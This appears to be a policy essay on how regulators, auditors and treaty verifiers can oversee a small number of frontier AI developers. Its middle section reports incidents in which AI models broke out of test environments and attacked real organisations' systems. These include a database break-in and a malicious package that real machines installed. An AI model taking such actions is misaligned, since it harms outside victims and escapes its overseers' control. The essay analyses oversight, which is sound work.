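Meta scored slightly above average in the full group but well below average among American-owned companies. The full group also includes the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. None of these four scored above 0.88, so they lower the average. A regulator that included them to get a larger sample would be holding Meta to a lower standard.

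Some of the institute's findings let overseers judge a developer against its peers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, which makes it hard for the other seven to argue that such a policy is impractical. Five of the nine had published a framework for managing severe risks. By August 2025, twenty companies had promised such a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published one.

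Comparing developers does not help an overseer spot a safety practice that all of them neglect. None of the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. No company scored above D+ on preparing for extreme risks. Even the leader got only a C+ overall, because the institute's experts graded against absolute standards. An overseer that only compared companies with the average would have passed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind comfortably.

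### One company's disclosure and another's records

An overseer or another developer can learn where to look from one developer's accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment in an incident that reached Hugging Face. Anthropic responded two days later by starting to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

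The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. In the last, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

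The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic did not notice them for up to three months. The two victims it managed to reach before publishing had not noticed them either, so an overseer relying on complaints would not have learned of them.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search, prompted by the rival's disclosure, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious.

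It isn't clear that a merged company would have done worse. It would have had both sets of records, and OpenAI's accident would have given it the same reason to search them. But Anthropic probably found it easier to publish its own failure, and riskier to keep quiet, because a competitor had already publicly admitted to a similar one. A merged company would not have had such a competitor. This is only one case, and Anthropic might have found the incidents eventually anyway.

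Rivalry also affected how Anthropic described what it found. In its July report, Anthropic listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's and described its own as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. It partly retracted this in the later assessment. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Overseers should be very sceptical when a company compares itself with a competitor.

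The incidents also illustrate the correlation in the formula. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The OpenAI break-in happened during a run of CyberGym, a set of hacking tests that Anthropic also used, so Anthropic audited its own CyberGym runs with particular care. Because the companies worked in similar ways, trouble at one helped the other decide where to search, but this similarity also makes them all more likely to fail together.

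### Who could expose wrongdoing

Forethought's point that a single project would face fewer capable critics applies most to critics who work for rival developers. Academics and government testers have some of the skill needed to expose wrongdoing, but a rival's staff know from experience how companies train models and where they cut corners. They also have a commercial motive to expose a competitor's wrongdoing. Forethought suggests that competitors may scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer models if customers want them and can tell the difference.

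Opportunities for such scrutiny fall quickly as the number of developers shrinks. If each developer could test every other, six developers would allow 30 tests, three would allow six, and two would allow two. Companies may not use these opportunities, and the 2025 exercise involved only one pair. Testing a rival's public model is also unlikely to reveal everything that matters. For example, if someone had trained a model to secretly serve one person, outsiders might never try the input that triggers that behavior.

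To learn that kind of secret, an overseer would probably need an insider. Employees who object to what their company is doing can complain internally, go public or leave. A person with rare skills risks less by doing any of these if five other companies might hire them than if only one might. With a single developer, losing the job would mean giving up frontier work altogether, and that risk might keep some people quiet. Those who did leave would also have no other developer to take their knowledge of safer methods to.

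Some AI developers' staff have left to start a rival or have criticized the industry publicly, though these cases don't isolate the effect of having several employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes, but few people could do the same now that a frontier model costs so much to train. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said while still working there that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so staff can evidently speak out at at least some companies without resigning.

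Internal reporting looks less safe at some other developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their whistleblowing policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Having another employer to go to matters more when staff can't rely on internal protection. But a rival might hesitate to hire someone known for exposing a previous employer, so with six developers, a whistleblower may have fewer than five real alternatives.

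### Rivals that hide, game and race

Competing companies have reasons to hide information as well as to reveal it. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and the institute can't verify what the others told it. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Public tests of released models also don't cover what happens inside the companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally.

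A lone developer could hide all the same things, however, and overseers would have no other developer to compare it with. xAI answered the questionnaire for the previous edition but not for the July one, and its refusal was conspicuous because all four of its American-owned rivals replied. Competitors may also know things about a company that it would rather keep private, and *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, a paper on the economics of regulation, argues that regulators should find ways to extract this information from them.

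Companies can also game a comparison by training their models to do well on the test. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything can't score well. These precautions are only a partial fix. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that nobody has settled how to compare safeguards across models, so each company can point to whichever test suits it.

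A better objection is the danger that rivals will cut safety work to keep pace, since a lone developer would face much less of this pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that some of them made their commitments depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that each company can slow itself but not the others, so one that pauses may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

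Comparing companies with the average can hide a decline they all share. In Shleifer's scheme, the benchmark falls as companies cut costs, which is what the regulator wants, but safety work is also a cost. If six developers each cut the share of attacks their models resist from 80% to 60%, each still matches its benchmark, and an overseer that looked only at the gaps between developers and their benchmarks would miss the decline.

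An overseer can avoid this by comparing rival developers to find out what is possible, then setting a minimum that doesn't drop when their practices get worse. FAR.AI does this with its standard, which compiles defences that developers already use, and asks all developers to meet it. A company might delay a new safeguard if it expected the safeguard to become compulsory, although it might also like to see its competitors forced to pay for one.

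A minimum standard for safeguards would not stop companies from racing to build more capable models. Forethought is unsure whether competition on safety would outweigh the pressure to cut corners. If regulation can curb the worst of the racing, as Forethought expects, an overseer could keep several developers to compare without accepting all the haste their competition causes. But the overseer would need the power to enforce the minimum standard, and most overseers now lack it.

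## Auditors and evaluators who depend on a few developers

Most overseers can't force a developer to do anything, so the United States now relies heavily on auditors that developers hire. An external auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims and controls, whether the developer hired it or someone else assigned it. When two developers merge, a regulator has less work, but an auditor may lose a customer, and an auditor with few possible customers has reason to keep each one happy.

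### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official name for AI. The text itself, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, takes up a single page. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

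- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

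The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Sixty companies probably couldn't have agreed to all this in an afternoon, so concentration helped make the accord possible. But the accord doesn't cover every frontier developer. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the government, did not sign it.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors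 a month before they have to settle the standards, so an auditor could sign a contract without knowing what it will be checking the company against.

Both the accord and the deadlines are voluntary. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, although Trump called them "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines without ever receiving an audit report. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, adds that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.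 The former telecoms regulator Tom Wheeler complains more broadly that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

The accord's defenders say it is only a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Londono, at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment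 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Trump justified self-policing partly on practical grounds, saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily.

The defenders reasonably point out that Congress was at an impasse, so the likely alternative to a voluntary audit this winter was no audit at all. Some strong institutions also began this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older ways of holding people to account and found that almost all started as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among banks and later became law. But a list of familiar institutions leaves out the voluntary schemes that failed, so it can't show how often such schemes grow into strong institutions.

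According to the accord, laws may eventually follow. Illinois is already the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor. An auditor that finds something embarrassing may not get another contract if it reports it, but risks its reputation if it hides it. Economist Linda DeAngelo's 1981 paper *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* argues that auditors with more clients have more reason to be honest, because they have more business to lose if a dishonest report comes to light.

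A simple version of this argument shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose an auditor has n clients who each pay the same fee. If it gives one of them a bad report, that client leaves with probability p. If it covers up the problem instead, the truth comes out with probability q and all n clients leave. An auditor that cared only about money would report honestly when

q × n > p

The table uses invented values of 40% for p and 10% for q, and measures losses in annual fees from one client.

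| Arrangement | Clients per auditor | Expected loss from honesty | Expected loss from a cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one auditor | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Six developers, three auditors | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Six developers, two auditors | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Six developers, one auditor | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Auditor with many clients outside AI | 100 | 0.4 | 10 |

With these numbers, an auditor gains from honesty only if it has at least five clients. Six developers are too few to give several specialist auditors five clients each, but sixty could support ten auditors with six clients each.

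Giving all six developers to one auditor weakens the assumptions behind the table, even though it looks like a solution there. If no other firm is qualified, a developer can't easily leave after a bad report or a scandal. The auditor then has little to fear in either case, so its honesty depends mostly on its professional standards.

The model also leaves out what the other developers learn. In an industry of six companies, a harsh report is likely to reach all the auditor's other potential clients. A developer with good controls might want the strict auditor, because its approval would mean more to customers and investors, while a developer with weak controls would look for a more lenient one. The accord doesn't prevent this. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules for the audit market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

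General audit firms depend less on any single developer. Schellman assesses cybersecurity across the technology industry, and the four large accounting firms have even more clients elsewhere. But they may know less about frontier models. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and are attacked, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither skill qualifies someone to judge everything. A developer could hire both kinds of firm, but if it combined their findings itself, it could play down whatever it disliked. Having someone else assign the auditor would remove the threat of losing the contract.

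### Independence in a small field

The evaluator METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, so it doesn't have the fee problem in the same form. Critics still question its independence, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. They also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk.

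The most specific complaint is about METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Critics also noted that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

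METR's answer about the dates deals with the formal conflict of interest, since the investigator's spouse was not on the board during the investigation. It doesn't settle whether a board appointment was already under discussion, or whether the investigator felt well disposed towards OpenAI for other reasons. Nobody has shown that either affected the findings, and METR's August report included a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that about 700 of its agents joined the attack.

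Even though METR refuses fees, it still depends on developers for access to models, and often to staff and internal records. METR has acknowledged that developers gave it free access and computing credits for its tests. A developer can't cut off METR's income, but it could refuse the next request for access. If one of six developers refused, METR could still study the other five, but if there were only one developer, a refusal would end most of METR's work on frontier models.

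The number of developers also limits how strict a conflict-of-interest rule can be. An overseer could bar evaluators from checking a company where they or a close relative had recently worked. With six developers, a former OpenAI researcher could still check the other five. With two, the researcher could check only their former employer's sole competitor. With one, the rule would exclude almost everyone who had recently trained a frontier model.

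### Employee-level access

An auditor's findings depend on what it is allowed to see. Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. An auditor with few other potential clients has little leverage to demand a wider assignment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier and promised that, as a first step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed OpenAI to the same step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

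An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. The evaluator could examine models before release, read internal discussions and notice when a manager overruled a warning. An outside auditor who visits once a year sees mainly what the company has prepared. With permanent access, an embedded evaluator could also examine the models that developers use internally, which public tests miss.

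In the OpenAI incident, some engineers saw unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, Rosenbacke and colleagues report. An evaluator embedded at the company might have heard about the traffic two months before the audit. But the engineers knew the systems better than a newcomer would, so an evaluator would have helped only by being more suspicious than they were or by having more time to follow up.

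Having few developers makes this sort of access practical. If each developer needed five embedded evaluators, six developers would need 30 people and sixty would need 300. Each team would need months to learn how a company's systems and management worked. The developers would also have to trust these people with valuable secrets, which is easier with a small group that they have vetted.

The same arrangement encourages the evaluators to see things as the company does. They would eat lunch with its engineers, ask them to explain unfamiliar code and need their help every day. They would probably come to like some of the engineers, and might want to work at the company. They would also hear the company's reasons for each decision in far more detail than anybody else's objections. The cultural capture described earlier could develop this way without anyone intending it. Rosenbacke and colleagues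 ask whether evaluators can be independent, "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it", even when they work in its building. Under both pledges, the developer still decides whether to grant access, and it can generally withdraw access it has granted voluntarily.

### Who reads the report, and what happens if it is bad

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to an independent committee of the developer's board. The four commitments don't require the developer to publish the report or send it to the government. A conscientious committee might accomplish a lot with a confidential report, because staff may speak more freely when their words won't be made public. But if the committee ignores the report, outsiders may never find out.

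Six reports a year would be few enough for a regulator, or even a determined journalist, to read closely. They would also allow yardstick comparison if the auditors used similar methods. But Desai warns that under the accord two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. A report with fewer adverse findings might then reflect only a less rigorous audit.

Anonymity is difficult in such a small industry. An auditor with forty clients can reveal that three of them failed a certain test without exposing anyone, but if an auditor with two clients reveals that one failed, readers will guess which it was, and the client that passed will probably deny that it failed. This makes it harder for frontier AI developers to learn from anonymous accounts of mistakes, which have taught people in aviation and medicine a lot.

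If an auditor reports a serious weakness, the developer's board committee is supposed to make sure the developer deals with it. Desai considers a case where the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope of the audit. The auditor can stand by the evidence, but the developer decides whether to run more tests, fix the weakness or delay a release. An auditor could resign in protest, which would attract attention in an industry of six, but it would lose a large share of its business, and the accord wouldn't stop the developer from hiring a replacement.

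Embedded evaluators would see more than an ordinary auditor but would have no more power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, at most developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They suggest judging any system of control by how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. Developers could publish that number for challenges made by their external auditors. A zero might mean that the company made no mistakes, but after a few years it would more strongly suggest that the company was ignoring its auditors.

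### Examiners who work inside banks

American regulators have stationed examiners at the largest banks for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how working inside a company affects its overseers. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done better. Beim interviewed staff and wrote a confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), which the official inquiry into the crisis later made public.

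Beim reported that some staff thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. One employee described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. But much of the report concerned the New York Fed's own management. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and a habit of seeking consensus weakened what they wrote. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, and making it safe for them to do so.

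The report is good evidence of how the supervisors saw themselves, but weaker evidence that working inside banks caused the problem. Beim conducted the interviews after the crisis, when people were looking for faults, and had no comparison group of supervisors who worked from a distance. Regulators who visited their companies less often also missed the crisis. The banking research described earlier also found that more supervisory hours were associated with fewer bad loans, so close supervision has benefits that can't be seen by studying one failure.

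Some of the same complaints arose again a few years later. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In them, supervisors discussed a deal that troubled them and then raised it mildly with the bank. Segarra claimed the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

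The Federal Reserve has since moved much of the authority over the largest banks from New York to a committee led from Washington. This separates the people who know a bank best from those who make the important decisions about it. An AI overseer could do the same by having embedded evaluators collect evidence and colleagues elsewhere write the conclusions. Those colleagues would understand the company less well, since they would know it only through what the evaluators told them.

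### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a stronger version of embedding. It began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and normally keeps at least two at each site. The plant's owner can't choose the inspectors or withhold their pay. The owner does pay fees to the NRC, but the law requires them however strict the inspections are. The NRC has long limited inspectors to seven years at any one plant.

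These protections did not prevent a serious failure at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the damage. Inspectors knew about acid deposits but, like OpenAI's engineers, missed the significance of the information they had.

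NRC headquarters, further from the plant, made the more troubling decision. In late 2001 it suspected that plants like Davis-Besse might have cracks, and it considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but it let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general found that headquarters did this largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner, though the NRC's chairman disputed the finding. If the inspector general was right, the officials who gave the company the most leeway were those who saw it least often. Moving decisions away from the site may keep friendships there from influencing them, but officials elsewhere can still be swayed by concern for the company's finances.

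### Whether overseers who know a company prosecute it less

The best-known test of closeness comes from *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), a study by the criminologists Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite of 96 Australian agencies that regulated business in fields such as mine safety, food and pollution. Among other things, it tested whether a theory of the sociologist Donald Black applied to regulators. Black had argued that people are less likely to use the law against those they are close to, so neighbours are more likely than strangers to settle a dispute out of court.

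The results supported the theory. Agencies tended to prosecute less when they regulated few companies, when those companies were in a single industry, and when inspectors often dealt with the same ones. An overseer of six frontier developers would meet all three conditions, and embedding evaluators in those companies would take the repeated contact to an extreme.

This is a correlation across agencies, and other differences between them could explain it. An industry with few companies usually has large ones, which can afford good lawyers. An agency that visits a mine every month can also get hazards fixed by asking, so it may have less need to prosecute. Fewer prosecutions would count as capture only if the public was worse off as a result, which the study couldn't determine. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres later argued that repeated dealings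 help a regulator and a company cooperate but also encourage capture and corruption. They thought persuasion worked best when the regulator had severe penalties in reserve, but most overseers of AI would have to rely on persuasion alone.

Later studies get closer to the cause by looking at individual inspectors. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) studied inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with a home's problems and being reluctant to take tough action were only weakly related to one another. An inspector who likes a company may still be willing to punish it, so friendliness by itself is poor evidence of capture.

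*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, is more worrying for AI auditors. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had personally audited the factory before, and when the factory, rather than the brand it supplied, paid for the audit. Factories may improve between visits, which could explain part of the first result. But the payment arrangement behind the second closely resembles the accord, under which the audited company is also the auditor's customer.

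### Rotation when there are few places to go

Moving overseers between companies is the usual remedy for too much familiarity, and some evidence suggests that it changes what people report. Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. An officer's career would suffer more if a successor uncovered a problem than if the officer admitted it first. An embedded evaluator who expected to be replaced next year might likewise prefer to report a weakness now.

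Rotation gets harder as the number of developers falls. If evaluators can spend only five years with each developer and can't return, six developers would give them 30 years of work, which is most of a career, but two would give them only ten. The NRC can move its inspectors among more than fifty sites, so it can enforce its limit without losing experienced people.

AI developers also have more secrets to keep from one another than nuclear plants do. OpenAI might object to an evaluator who had just spent five years learning Anthropic's training methods, and Anthropic would have even more reason to object. A year's break between postings would let some of those secrets go out of date, but it would keep about one evaluator in six away from the developers at any time. A single developer would have no rivals to keep secrets from, but evaluators would have no other developer to move to, so each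 rotation would take a trained evaluator out of frontier AI. Before long, the only people with long experience of the developer's systems would be its own staff.

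## Checking agreements between states

A treaty verifier has to worry that a government is helping its developers cheat, which isn't usually a concern for an auditor hired by a developer. If the United States and China agreed to pause frontier AI development, each would want proof that the other had stopped, and the other's government would have the most to hide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one proposal for such a pause, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The two countries would pause from 2035 to 2040, declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips, and train models only in audited data centres.

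No agreement of this kind exists, so the research consists mostly of designs, feasibility estimates and comparisons with arms control.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, start from a country that declares its large computing sites and what it does with them. The verifier then has to establish four things:

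- The chips really did the work that the country declared.
- That work followed the rules, for example because a model passed the required tests before release.
- The declared sites did no other large job on the side.
- The country has no large sites that it didn't declare.

A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the verifier checks worst. If the verifier had a 95% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a careful cheat would build a hidden site.

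Inspectors could check a declared training run by asking for its code, data and intermediate results and repeating random segments on computers that both sides trust. If the results don't roughly match, the declaration is probably false. To look for undeclared work, they could measure how much power the chips draw and see whether the declared jobs account for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check, in which the verifier records a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work fits the record. All of these methods check one site at a time, and none can find a hidden site.

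Most of the technical checks aren't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a cruder fallback for cases where inspectors can't verify what some chips are doing. The operator must switch those chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

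### Developers, sites and suppliers

People who argue that concentration makes a treaty easier to verify may be thinking of the number of developers, computing sites, or chip suppliers. These numbers can change independently, since five developers can rent space in one data centre and one developer can own fifty data centres.

| Check | The number it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Suppliers |
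| Site inspections and cameras | Sites |
| Workload records and power measurements | Sites |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Sites, and how large they are |
| Resident auditors and signed statements from staff | Developers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Developers, and how many people would know of a breach |

Advanced AI chips already depend on very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. A register could track each new chip from the plant to a declared site, and owners would have to report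 every sale or move. Scher and Thiergart think this would work better than searching for secret data centres. A merger between two developers wouldn't make chips easier to track, because the same plants would still make them.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. These would cover where chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. Having fewer developers would make it easier to check who uses the chips, but not where they are.

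Fewer sites would help a verifier, since each one needs inspectors, cameras and guards. But Scher and Thiergart point out that this benefit depends on where the chips are and has little to do with who owns or uses them. A country could keep five competing developers and still give a verifier much of what people hope to get from a merger, by requiring the developers to house their chips in a few shared data centres.

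The number of sites covered also depends on the treaty's terms. RAND's paper considers clusters of thousands of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would monitor any cluster as powerful as 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. At that threshold, a verifier would have to visit universities and ordinary companies with no connection to frontier AI, and the number of frontier developers would hardly affect its workload.

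The number of developers matters most if a treaty restricts research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the well-known models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No inspector could find every cluster that small, so the verifier has to watch the researchers. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations and having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Each extra organisation would need its own auditors and signed statements.

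### Looking for hidden sites

A register of new chips does not cover the chips that countries already have. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Far fewer chips have been located. Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

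Satellites can find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

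Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw steady power all day.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a country could build underground or underwater. But they add that an unusual building needs specialist contractors, any of whom might talk. Finding a hidden site therefore depends a great deal on how many people know about it and how freely they can speak.

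### Two countries with the same computing power

Imagine two countries that each have 2 million AI chips, spread equally over twenty sites. In one, five private companies own four sites each, while in the other a single state project owns all twenty. Suppose a verifier needs ten inspectors for each site and five resident auditors for each developer.

| | Five companies | One state project |
|---|---|---|
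| Site inspectors | 200 | 200 |
| Resident auditors | 25 | 5 |
| Total staff | 225 | 205 |
| Employees signing statements, at five per developer | 25 | 5 |
| Domestic rivals of each developer | 4 | 0 |

The verifier needs about 9% fewer staff with the state project. The reduction is small because, as in the staffing formula for domestic oversight, most of the work doesn't depend on the number of developers.

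Suppose somebody moves 100,000 chips to a hidden site and fifty people know. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of telling the verifier within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. In the country with five companies, a rival might also notice that engineers had disappeared from their usual work or that a large order of chips had never reached a known data centre. If each of the four rivals had a 10% chance of noticing and reporting this, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 60%. In the country with one project, it would stay at about 40%, or drop to 22% if strict secrecy laws halved each person's chance of talking.

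These probabilities are invented, and real accomplices aren't independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, but such teams could shrink as AI systems do more of the work.

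The example probably also overestimates how likely rivals are to report a breach. They would have good reason to report a competitor that broke the treaty on its own. But if their government had ordered the breach, it could tell them to keep quiet, and some would do so willingly out of patriotism or for the sake of a contract. The 60% might then fall most of the way back to 40%. On the other hand, a government that wanted to cheat would have to take the chips and engineers from companies whose managers and shareholders would want to know where they had gone, whereas a state project could move them with an internal order.

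### Why one project might be easier to check

The best argument for a single project is that the government running it can't use ignorance as an excuse for a breach. If inspectors find a hidden site that belongs to a private company, its government can claim that it didn't know. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting breaches on their territory, so that a failure to report would itself be a sign of complicity. That would help, but the two sides could still argue for months about what the government knew. A government that runs the only project also makes one set of declarations, in one format, and has full authority to correct them.

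A single project also allows a simpler rule. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a US-led group of countries jointly set up one project and ban all other frontier training. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. An inspector could establish a breach by finding an unapproved run of that size, without judging whether the model was safe.

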